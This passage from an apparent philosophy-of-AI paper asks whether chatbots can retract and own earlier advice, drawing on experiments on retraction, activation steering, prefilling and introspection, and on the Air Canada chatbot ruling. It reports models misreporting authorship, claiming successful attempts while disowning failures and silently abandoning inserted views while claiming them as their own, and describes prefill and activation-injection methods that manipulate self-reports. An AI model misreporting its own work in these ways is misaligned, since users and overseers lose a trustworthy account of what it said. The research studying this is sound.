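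Bussière-Caraes and colleagues treat a retraction as a proposal, which other people can refuse. If someone bets sixpence on rain, looks at the forecast and tries to back out, the other party can answer "Too late." Kukla objects that on this view nobody who said "I retract" would be retracting. For drug advice, this dispute matters less than when the retraction comes, since a patient has little reason to hold the pharmacist to a mistake. Kukla thinks people may be unable to retract advice once others have made elaborate plans around it, and that after harmful advice they should accept responsibility and help repair the damage. If the patient has already taken both drugs for a month, the repair should include checking her kidneys.

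### Withdrawing an answer unprompted

A chatbot might withdraw a claim in the same reply without being asked, after a user challenges it, or after the conversation has ended. Yang and Jia (2025) tested unprompted withdrawal in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes*. Such withdrawal is useful because users may not think to ask the chatbot to check its claims.

The researchers chose questions that language models often get wrong, such as naming a politician born in New York City or a child of a given parent. Suppose a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the question about New York. In a separate exchange, the researchers asked it where she was born. If it answered Chicago, they kept the example, because the model could recognise its mistake. They then put the original question and answer back into the context, as if the model had just written her name, and let it continue. They did the same with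 right answers, to see whether it would withdraw those too. Another model judged whether each continuation admitted that the answer was wrong, and it agreed with human judges on 77 of 80 examples.

Yang and Jia used two measures:

Recall = wrong answers retracted ÷ all wrong answers

Precision = wrong answers retracted ÷ all answers retracted

A model that never retracts anything has a recall of 0, while one that retracts everything has perfect recall but a precision only as high as the share of its answers that were wrong.

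| Model | Recall, two conditions | Precision, two conditions | Recall, named parent | Precision, named parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The models seldom withdrew a wrong answer, but most of the answers they withdrew were wrong. The percentages imply that Llama 3.1 retracted about 155 of 601 wrong answers and 17 of 601 right ones on the two-condition questions. Lack of knowledge can't explain why it retracted so few of its wrong answers, because the test included only mistakes that the model could recognise when asked separately.

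Models fail to retract mistakes partly because they often stop writing too soon. On the two-condition questions, Llama 3.1 ended its sentence right after the name 74% of the time. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to write something about the person, its recall rose to 57%. The extra word made no real difference on the questions about parents.

### An internal sign of error

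Yang and Jia looked for a further cause in the network's internal activity just after the answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones on 2,400 examples from three other question sets. They call what the probe detects the model's "belief" at that moment. On the models' own answers, the probe was rather poor at predicting whether an answer was right, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. A model could therefore say Clinton was born in Chicago when asked directly, but still show the internal pattern typical of a right answer when it named her as someone born in New York.

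The researchers then changed the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour would follow. They averaged the internal activity for right answers and for wrong answers, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction, v. At the last token of an answer, they replaced the activity h with

h′ = h ± αv

where α sets the strength of the push. A push towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and a push towards "right" brought the rate down almost to zero.

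This is good evidence that the pattern influences retraction, but the 70% includes right answers. In the version with the added "is", a push towards "wrong" made Llama 3.1 retract 97% of its wrong answers to the two-condition questions. Only 50% of the answers it retracted were wrong, so it must have retracted nearly all its right answers too. Pushing works better as a remedy if a separate probe first picks out the answers that are probably wrong. Llama 3.1 then retracted 74% of its wrong answers, up from 26%, and 81% of the answers it retracted were wrong.

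Fine-tuning on examples of right and wrong answers further raised its recall on the two-condition questions to 85%, but precision fell to 78%. By the same calculation as before, the share of right answers it withdrew rose from about 3% to about 24%.

"Belief" may be too strong a word for what the probe detects. The pattern could be something narrower, such as a sign that the next words are likely to raise an objection. Yang and Jia trained the probe without any examples of retraction, and the model's uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than the probe did. That makes the narrower reading less likely but doesn't exclude it.

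All three models date from 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the newer models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested had the same underlying problem: they left steps in their proofs that the same models rejected when asked about them separately. That test counted only the mistakes that remained in the finished proofs, so it doesn't show how many the models caught earlier.

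### "Wait, that's wrong"

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, because these models often retract claims, with phrases like "Wait, no, that's not right". They add that the models also explore alternatives needlessly.

It is doubtful that these phrases retract anything. A retraction needs an earlier claim to withdraw, and a pharmacist who mutters "ibuprofen's fine, no, wait, she's on lisinopril" while reading a chart hasn't advised anybody yet. A model's reasoning is usually more like this muttering than like advice. The user may never see it, and products that display it normally present it as working, not as the answer. In the test with Hillary Clinton's name, by contrast, the name was already part of the answer. Withdrawing it there would count as retraction on Caponetto's account, which includes taking something back immediately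 after saying it.

A system that acts while it reasons can make a claim before it has finished reasoning. Suppose it sends the patient's doctor a note approving the combination and then writes "Wait, that's wrong" in its reasoning. The doctor still has the note, so the system has to send a correction.

The patient is better off if a mistake never reaches her. But the number of times a model writes "wait" mainly indicates how often it reconsiders a draft. It is weak evidence of whether the model will take back an answer it has already given, because a model could correct itself many times while drafting and still defend a wrong answer afterwards.

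### After a challenge

Reasoning can also help a model correct an answer it has already given, as it did when Lee gave Qwen3-4B room for a long reply. But even a corrected answer may not make clear what the model has withdrawn. "You're right, I apologise for the confusion. Paracetamol is a good choice for back pain" apologises and gives sound advice, but it doesn't tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen. A better reply would identify the earlier claim, withdraw it, explain the mistake and warn her about anything else she may have concluded from it.

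The withdrawn claim also remains in the context, so the model goes on processing it alongside the retraction. Suppose the patient next asks for a plan to manage her back pain over the week, and the chatbot includes ibuprofen for Thursday. On Caponetto's view, the chatbot would have retracted its claim and then behaved inconsistently, assuming it had made an assertion in the first place. On the view Kukla shares with Steinberg, the retraction would have failed. The stricter view is safer for the patient, because a well-phrased retraction doesn't help her if the chatbot then recommends the same tablets. Asking for a plan is an easy way to check whether the chatbot still relies on the withdrawn claim.

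### When the conversation is over

Even a perfect retraction changes only the context of one conversation. The model's weights stay the same, so if it approved the combination in 80% of conversations before, about 800 of the next thousand people who ask the same question will get the advice it just retracted. The patient would also have an 80% chance of getting that advice in a new conversation, unless a memory feature carried the correction over.

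This looks like the partial retraction that Kukla rules out, in which a speaker takes back a claim for one person but lets it hold for everyone else. One could reply that each conversation contains a separate claim, and that the chatbot withdrew the only one it had made to her. A pharmacist who gives ten patients the same advice also makes ten claims. But once the pharmacist sees her mistake, she can stop giving the advice and phone the other nine patients. The model will keep making its claim in other conversations, and in an ordinary chat product it cannot contact anyone else.

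The developer can do more, by training a new version of the model or by adding an instruction about the two drugs to the text that its software inserts into every conversation. Either change may improve the answers that later patients get, although retraining can also make a model lose right answers, as Yang and Jia's fine-tuning did. Neither change helps people who already have the advice. If the developer updates the model without telling them, it is acting like the pharmacist who checks the chart after closing time and says nothing.

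Academic journals can reach at least some of the people who relied on a mistake. When a journal retracts an article, it normally publishes a notice that identifies the article, who is retracting it and why. The article usually stays online, clearly marked as retracted, so anyone who follows an old citation can see what happened. Kukla compares retraction to kintsugi, the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery with precious metal so that the cracks still show. A journal's notice similarly keeps the mistake visible, unlike an unannounced model update, which hides it.

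According to Caponetto, a publisher that retracts a journal article withdraws its own act of publication, by which it had committed itself to the integrity of the research. It doesn't retract the author's claims, and the author remains committed to them. By the same reasoning, a developer could withdraw any backing it had given to its chatbot's advice, but it could retract the advice itself only if the advice had been the developer's own claim.

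If the company behind an AI system made the original claim, replacing the model wouldn't prevent it from taking the claim back. In 2018, Amnesty International withdrew an award from Aung San Suu Kyi in a letter from a secretary general who hadn't been in office when she received it in 2009. Caponetto argues that Amnesty was still taking back its own act, because it was the speaker both times.

A notice about chatbot advice would be harder to write than one about an article. Every reader of an article sees the same text, but the approval of ibuprofen may exist in thousands of wordings, some with sensible warnings. The developer would have to say which model versions gave the advice, between which dates, and what was wrong with it. To find the people affected, it would also have to search users' stored conversations about their health, and many users might not welcome that. A less intrusive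 option is to check an old conversation only when its owner reopens it. The patient who came back after a week would then see the correction directly above the advice.

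## Owning claims made earlier

If the patient saw a correction above last week's advice, she would learn what was wrong with it, but not whether the chatbot she is typing to now made the mistake, or whether the speaker that made it stands by everything else it said. When people hold a speaker to an earlier claim, they assume that the speaker still exists, can find out what it said, and accepts responsibility for defending or withdrawing the claim.

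Any of these can be missing at a pharmacy counter. A stand-in who reads the pharmacist's notes knows what advice the patient received, but he didn't give it. Another pharmacist gave the advice but can't recall it after a head injury. A third remembers it perfectly but says, "Yes, that's what I thought last week," as if she were talking about a stranger. She would probably annoy the patient most, because she could answer for the advice but doesn't.

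### Memory, promises and past beliefs

In "Content Preservation" (1993), the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that memory preserves the earlier steps of a long argument, along with the thinker's entitlement to them. A mathematician who proves a lemma on page one and uses it on page four relies on memory, but she doesn't add the premise "I remember proving this". If she needed evidence about her own past thoughts at every step, a long proof would be partly about her own history.

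A pharmacist can lose this kind of hold on a claim and still have a record of it. She might find "ibuprofen OK with lisinopril" in her own handwriting and not know why she wrote it. The note is evidence that someone competent once thought so, and it would be about as strong in a colleague's handwriting. Yet she is still the one who has to work out whether the claim is right, and Burge's account of memory doesn't explain why.

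Paul Ricoeur's *Oneself as Another* (1990) distinguishes two ways of remaining oneself over time. One is character, the lasting dispositions by which others recognise a person. The other is keeping one's word, which a person can do even after her wishes and opinions have changed. A promise to help a friend move house matters most when she no longer feels like helping. Claims differ from promises, since the pharmacist never promised to keep believing what she said about ibuprofen. But she can still answer for it, whether by defending the advice or by withdrawing it.

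Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) explains what is wrong with saying "that's what I thought last week". Someone asked whether she thinks it will rain normally answers by looking at the sky rather than by examining her own mind. She can also learn about her beliefs as an observer would, for instance from a therapist, and report them without endorsing them. Moran borrows Sartre's example of a gambler who resolved yesterday to stop gambling. At the table tonight, he can treat his resolution as a fact about himself and wonder how strong it will prove, or he can treat it as a decision that is his to uphold. If he only predicts whether he will keep it, it no longer functions as a decision.

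A speaker can take the same two attitudes toward a claim she made earlier. She can report that she believed the combination was safe, which can be accurate whatever she thinks now. She can also answer the patient's question of whether it is safe. If the two answers differ, a speaker who owns the earlier claim will see that she has to explain the difference. A chatbot can easily give both answers, so a better sign of ownership is whether it explains any difference between them.

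### Who "you" might be

Suppose that on Monday version A of a model tells the patient she can take ibuprofen. On Thursday the company replaces it with version B, under the same product name. The following Monday she reopens the conversation and asks, "Do you still think I can take it?" Version B processes her question along with the old text, so it isn't obvious what "you" refers to.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who use chatbots are talking to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, discusses the candidates Chalmers considers for what users are talking to: the model, the hardware running a copy of it, a virtual instance that can move between machines,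 and the thread of a conversation. Chalmers rejects the model and the hardware, and favours virtual entities bound to conversation-based threads of memory.

Hardware is a poor candidate for what a user is talking to, because one machine serves many users and successive replies to one user can come from different machines. Congdon objects that Chalmers concentrates on such mechanical matters and leaves out phenomenology, roughly what, if anything, it is like to be the thing the user is talking to. That may be a gap in a theory of artificial minds, but it matters less to the patient, whose question about what happened to the advice she was given is largely mechanical.

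If the speaker is the conversation, it survives the switch from A to B. But the conversation contains only a few hundred words about a sore back. Nearly everything else the quasi-agent seemed to believe came from A's weights, and some of it changed on Thursday. If a friend suddenly changed her opinions on hundreds of unrelated subjects, people would wonder what had happened to her. Conversations can also split. Many chat products let users edit an earlier message and continue from there, so the patient could end up with two conversations that both begin with Monday's approval, one of which might withdraw it while the other stands by it.

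Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds focus instead on the character that appears in the conversation. In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), they describe a chatbot as a system playing a part, such as a helpful assistant, which it could exchange for countless others from its training text. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly picks an object at the start, but a chatbot may not. In that case, it ends by naming an object that fits all its answers, and it may name a different one if the user regenerates the last reply. If it says "I was thinking of a giraffe", it is reporting a choice it had not made.

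Later evidence indicates, however, that a chatbot can have more or less settled on a topic before it starts writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and made similar requests about seven other subjects. Across 50 attempts at each request, the chat version concentrated much more heavily on one answer than the version trained only to predict text. Twenty questions demands more, because the model would have to stick with one object over many turns without writing it down.

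A company can preserve an assistant's character across model versions by training the new model to have the same manner and values, as a television serial can keep its detective when the writers change. In Ricoeur's terms, this preserves character but not the keeping of one's word. The same polite assistant can still tell one user to take ibuprofen and another to avoid it. Viewers can complain when the detective forgets that he has a brother, because the serial tells a single story, but nobody has made the assistant's millions of conversations consistent with each other.

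Jonathan Birch, in "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto" (2025), calls the persisting interlocutor an illusion because each reply comes from a separate episode of processing, possibly in a different data centre, and nobody is waiting at the other end while the user types. He is mainly concerned about people who take a chatbot for a friend or a conscious companion. His point has less force against the narrower idea that earlier claims can bind a conversation, because commitments don't need continuous activity. A parliament's laws, for example, stay in force during its summer recess.

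The switch from A to B affects the candidates differently:

| Candidate | After the switch | Access to Monday's advice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | A has gone, and B never gave the advice | Only through the text that B now processes | A gave other patients the opposite advice |
| This conversation | Continues, with many altered quasi-beliefs | Whatever text still fits in the context | Ends when she starts a new chat, and can split |
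| The trained character | Continues if B's training preserves it | None of its own | Appears in countless conversations that disagree |
| The product | Continues | Whatever the company keeps in her account | Has no view about drugs apart from the models it runs |

The conversation is the best candidate for owner of the earlier claim while the patient stays in it, and the product is a better one once she starts a new conversation. The weights are the worst candidate, although they are probably what people mean when they say "the model told me". The company may keep A's weights in storage after retiring it, and some models are interviewed before they are retired, but the patient can't ask A anything.

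### Reading a transcript and remembering

Version B is like the stand-in with the notes. It can read what A wrote, but it wasn't there when A wrote it. If the company had kept A, A might be doing more than reading what it had written.

A language model computes internal activity for every token in its context and normally stores some of the results to avoid recomputing them for each new word. The activity at a given token depends only on that token and the text before it. So even if the company deleted the stored results on Monday night, A could process the same transcript a week later and arrive at the same activity it had when it wrote the advice, apart from small numerical differences. B would compute different activity from the same words. In this respect, rereading gives a fixed model version more than it gives a person, who doesn't get back her earlier state of mind by rereading her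 diary.

This works only if the transcript is complete. Some products remove a model's written reasoning from the context after it answers, and then A can't restore the activity that went with that reasoning. Even with a complete transcript, we need experiments to find out whether a model uses any of this to recognise its own words.

### Planting an intention

Developers call it prefilling when somebody writes part of a model's reply for it, as Yang and Jia did to test retraction. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this to test whether Claude models compare a reply with what they had been about to say:

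1. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind.
2. He filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply.
3. He asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. It typically said that it was an accident.
4. He ran the test again, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it processed the sentence, before the inserted reply. The model now sometimes accepted the word as intended.

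The researcher found the pattern for "bread" by recording the model's activity after a request to talk about bread and subtracting its average activity for other words. When planting this pattern in the model worked, the model also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, much as people defend a choice they never made. In one example, it began to give such a reason, recognised how odd it was and backed away from it.

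Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word less often when he planted a match, provided he planted it slightly over halfway through the network's layers. Planting the match after the inserted word, while the model was processing his question about it, had no similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, showed larger reductions than the other Claude models, though many of the others showed some.

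The often-cited figure of about 20% comes from another of Lindsey's tests, in which Opus 4.1 had to detect and name a planted concept with no inserted word to judge. That test worked best at a different depth, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. Attempts to repeat it on other models have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, though it tested only two concepts on a compressed copy of the model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) finds that open models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably name it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model detected a concept planted earlier in the conversation about 40% of the time, with false alarms below 1%, but only when the prompt explained how this might be possible.

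Lindsey thinks that in the inserted-word test the models consult an earlier intention instead of working out again what they would have said. Alternatively, planting "bread" in the activity for a sentence may make bread seem a natural response to it, and the model could then judge the reply likely without consulting any plan. Lindsey checked that models could still copy out the sentence under the same treatment, so the planted word hadn't overwritten it. But he accepts that other mechanisms are possible between rereading the input and consulting an intention, and that the one involved may be shallow and specialised.

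### A follow-up on an open model

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B, though it isn't a fully independent replication because Lindsey worked on both tests. They asked the model to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and asked it afterward whether somebody had written the beginning. For the five subjects where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

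The researchers then replaced the stored activity for the user's message with activity from a different message, "Describe haggis". The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in activity from a request for a different topic led it to disown its answer in all eight subjects, at least for some timing of the swap. The swap still worked as late as when the model began to assess its answer. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on itself.

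Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the stored activity as a record of the model's intent. But that activity must also record the user's request, and the swap changes both. A model that seems to recall being asked to describe haggis would accept a reply about haggis, whatever it had planned. The cases without a swap are better evidence for intent, because the model flagged haggis even though it is a good answer to "think of a food". But the model could have done this by estimating how likely it was to choose haggis, which also requires no memory of a plan.

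The same researchers found a second sign that models treat their own words differently, this time without asking them anything. They measured the uncertainty of a model's next-token predictions by their entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% favourite and a 1% alternative give 0.06. Five chat models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by themselves and some by the others. Every one of them had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A version of Llama that had only learned to predict text didn't show it.

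This signal appears to be separate from the explicit verdicts. When Asvin G. and Lindsey swapped only the part of the model's activity that tracks entropy and surprise, its verdict on whether someone had inserted its words didn't change. The models tested are well behind current ones, and the prompts were simple.

### Accepting the wrong words

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on whole passages. They began with 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. Then they inserted text that argued for the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier words had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of the inserted passages, depending on where they appeared, and no untouched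 passages.

Given these rates, a model's denial that it wrote a passage is good evidence that the passage was inserted, but its claim to have written one is poor evidence of authorship. If half of all passages were inserted, between 39% and 48% of the passages the model claimed as its own would be inserted ones. More elaborate prompting raised its detection of inserted reasoning to 95%, so the low rates partly reflect how the researchers asked. But warning models in advance also made them disown more of their own text.

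A model can also change its position while still claiming the earlier statement as its own. In one version of the test, Wang and colleagues inserted a complete earlier reply, as if the model had written it, and then asked for a final answer. In 28% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted view towards its usual one, yet said when asked that all the earlier words were its own. In one example, the inserted reply praises blockbusters, and the model's final answer is "Honestly? Indie games," with no mention of having said otherwise. It was reasonable for the model to drop a view it never chose, but a speaker who contradicts what she thinks she just said should acknowledge the change.

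Models can judge whether they wrote something by cues that have little to do with memory. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mostly affected whether a model disowned a passage, while an unfamiliar preference mostly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. In one set of transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the software had left in another model's messages as evidence that it hadn't written them.

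In records of programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 also claimed authorship of successful attempts more often than of failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly everything, including most of its own successes. Either habit would be a problem in a pharmacist, who can't be held to advice she doesn't acknowledge giving.

When the researchers replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and asked the models only to continue, the models almost never mentioned the change. So the patient who reopens her conversation after the switch to B shouldn't expect B to mention that another version wrote the advice. If she asked and B said "that wasn't me", it would be right about who wrote the advice, but she would still need somebody to tell her whether to take the tablets.

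### What stored memory adds

In a new conversation, B depends on whatever the product's memory feature kept. Suppose it saved this note on Monday: "Takes lisinopril. Asked about ibuprofen for back pain. Said it was fine." With this note, B can say what advice she received. A careful system might also spot the mistake and correct it before she raises the subject.

The note doesn't contain the argument that the two drugs do different jobs, so neither B nor the patient can tell what else she may have concluded from that argument. It also doesn't show how confidently A gave the advice, or that A would have warned against ibuprofen in one conversation out of five. B may also be relying on a summary written by a separate program rather than on A's own account.

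A fuller record would fix much of this, but it wouldn't establish ownership. Suppose the patient copied all of Monday's conversation into a rival company's chatbot. That chatbot could repeat the advice word for word, give the reasons for it and even say "I told you", but nobody would think this made it answerable for the advice. Accurate recall is therefore weak evidence that a system owns a claim.

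How a system uses the record is better evidence. The patient could ask B whether her husband, who also takes lisinopril, can have some of her ibuprofen. If B relied on Monday's advice, or said that it was wrong and withdrew it, B would be treating the advice as something that still counts. B would not be doing so if it simply contradicted the advice while Monday's approval was in its context.

Marchal and colleagues expect future models to remember interactions over long periods, perhaps years, and to keep learning without separate retraining. If that learning changed the weights, there might be no clear moment when B replaced A. The advice could also change the same network that reasons about drugs, instead of coming back as a note for it to read. That would be closer to the memory Burge described, in which a conclusion stays available for further reasoning. It would also be harder to inspect,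 because the patient can read and correct a list of notes but not weights.

### A court whose judges change

Courts and companies have long made claims that outlast the people who made them. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups are agents in their own right, with judgments that don't reduce to those of their members. They build on a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described.

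A homeowner sues a builder before three judges. They agree that the builder is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and not otherwise. They disagree about the facts:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

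Each judge is consistent, but a court that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself. It would hold that there was a contract, that the builder broke it, and that he isn't liable for breaking it.

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When a group has to judge two propositions and their conjunction, here "there was a contract and he broke it", no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, give all members equal weight, decide every proposition by the same rule, and always produce complete and consistent group judgments. A group that treats its members equally and answers every question must decide some propositions partly by its judgments on others. The court might rule on the contract and the breach, and let those rulings determine liability even though two of the three judges reject liability.

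The puzzle also arises when the questions come up one at a time. In January the court rules by two to one that there was a valid contract. Clark retires, and Diaz, who shares his views, replaces him. In March the court rules by two to one that the builder broke the contract. Then Adams retires, and Evans, who thinks there was no contract and no breach, replaces her. By June, when liability comes up, all three sitting judges privately think that the builder isn't liable, but the court's earlier rulings imply that he is.

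The court can hold the builder liable, or it can reopen one of its rulings and explain why. List and Pettit describe a similar procedure, in which a group votes on each question as it arises, checks the result against its earlier judgments, and decides what to give up if they conflict. If the court declared the builder not liable and left both rulings in place, it would fail as a speaker, even though every judge believes he is not liable.

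A court can stand by its earlier rulings without a continuous stream of thought or a constant character. Diaz and Evans can't remember the January hearing because they weren't there. The ruling still binds them because a record shows what the court decided, rulings stand until the court overturns them under the rules they accepted on joining, and the homeowner can appeal if they ignore it.

Version B could be related to A in a similar way. The company could give B a record of the advice, and train or instruct B to treat the product's earlier claims as still in force until B openly withdraws them. B could then tell the patient, "On Monday you were told here that you could take ibuprofen. That was wrong, and I'm withdrawing it." This would be a decent diachronic self-account, and B wouldn't have to pretend to remember Monday's conversation.

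The comparison with a court is weaker here because a court gives one ruling in a case, whereas A was approving and rejecting the same combination of drugs in different conversations at the same time. Taking the majority answer across conversations wouldn't reliably produce a consistent view, because the judges' problem could recur. In most conversations A might say that a month of ibuprofen is risky with lisinopril, and in most that this patient will need a month of it, yet in most still tell her that she can take it. The company would need some way to decide which answer was the product's, as an appeal court settles disagreements between lower courts.

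The judges are also people, who understand that the ruling binds them and can object if a colleague forgets it. In "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), List compares groups with machines and argues that both raise the question of who is responsible for what they do. For a court, its members and the authorities above it are part of the answer. If B ignored the record, appealing to A or to a third version would not help the patient, and she would have to complain to the company.

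## Who answers when the system cannot

If the patient complains, the company may reply that nobody there gave her any advice. None of its staff saw her question or decided that people on lisinopril can take ibuprofen, and there was a warning under the chat window that the system could make mistakes. A court might make the company pay her anyway. But she also wanted somebody to explain why the combination was supposed to be safe, and she wouldn't get that from a payment.

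### Standing behind a machine

A person or organisation vouches for a machine's output by taking responsibility for its truth. Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot on 2,000 questions about drug combinations, finds that 95% of the answers are right, and tells patients they can rely on it. To vouch for all its answers responsibly, the hospital has to know which questions the test covered, how the testers established the right answers, and which version of the model they used. Its assurance is less reliable if patients ask about things the test didn't cover or the developer changes the model. Even if neither happens, the hospital can explain only why it let patients rely on the chatbot, not why a particular patient can take ibuprofen given the condition of her kidneys.

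A pharmacist could instead adopt a single answer as her own. She checks it against an interaction chart and the patient's records, then gives the advice in her own name. She doesn't need to know how the model produced the answer, because she now has her own reasons for it. This fails when she has too many answers to check. At two minutes each, 300 answers would take her ten hours, and if she signs them unread, the patient gets advice under her name that she hasn't assessed.

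In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, replied that "open" there only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake, and most of the posts disappeared. Bloom and eight other mathematicians later signed a document accompanying a machine-written proof. According to the blogger stephenvantran (2026), they first rewrote the proof for human readers and checked it against the related literature. By signing, they assured other mathematicians that people who understood the argument would defend it.

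A machine's claim can also bind an organisation that has never seen it, if the machine makes the claim on the organisation's behalf. This is called proxy assertion, and shop assistants do it whenever they quote a price. The owner needn't know about each quotation, but he has to know what he has put the assistant in charge of. The limits of that authority can be unclear, though a bookshop's chatbot presumably speaks for the shop about prices and probably doesn't when it discusses a customer's divorce. Proxy assertion suits claims the owner can make true, such as a misquoted price that he then honours, better than claims he can't, such as bad advice about medication.

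### A flight to Toronto

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a fare discount. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the airline's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's reply also linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied for the reduction six days after the first booking.

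Months later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The airline offered Moffatt a $200 coupon but not the refund. In effect, it was willing to correct the chatbot for future customers but not to reimburse a customer who had already relied on it.

Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". His description is often mistaken for the airline's own argument. Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline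 was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it had been careless in making the statement, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Much of the argument was about reliance. Air Canada said the correct policy was on the linked page, but couldn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. It also cited its contract terms but didn't produce them. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02.

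He didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything. The airline didn't tell him how the chatbot worked, and according to the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. His reasoning also combines two standards. One makes a company responsible for any false statement on its website, however careful it was, while the other, negligence, requires carelessness. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore win under the negligence standard, leaving the passenger with the loss.

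The ruling is a modest precedent. In a message to a lawyers' mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar disputes. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (Sookman, 2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt mainly with liability for pre-programmed tools.

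A later American case involved a different kind of claim, defamation. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the output. Moffatt, by contrast, had believed the chatbot, and the tribunal found that reasonable. If warnings can defeat a claim, a company could reduce its liability by adding warnings, without making its chatbot more accurate.

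### The socks and the cold dinner

Some philosophers think machines speak only by proxy. Löhr quotes Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who hold that language-generating systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. He also quotes Philip Nickel, who finds it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion.

Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through his imaginary Alexa 2.0 and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But suppose the owner asks it to turn on the oven at six, it answers "Ok, sure!", and he comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong, because the device is still learning, as the company warned. Löhr thinks that neither Amazon nor its engineers broke their word to the owner, since they could neither predict nor control what the device would say. Yet someone seems to owe him an explanation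 because of the device's answer.

Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. It differs from the gap people worry about after a self-driving car crashes, because the obligation is to one particular listener and can exist even if nobody was harmed. Critics of the usual responsibility gaps say some crashes are just accidents that nobody has to answer for. Löhr thinks this reply doesn't work for chatbots, because saying that the device agreed to turn on the oven already implies that somebody owes the owner something.

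Amazon's inability to predict the words doesn't seem decisive, since a newspaper's owner can't predict what the columnists will write either and may still have to answer for it. The warning matters more, because if Amazon has told the customer not to count on the device yet, perhaps nobody promised him dinner and there is no gap. But this defence would be less convincing from the company whose chatbot approved the ibuprofen. An airline can at least say that its business is flying people to Toronto, not answering questions, but a company that sells answers to every kind of question can hardly say the same.

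### Volunteers and crowds

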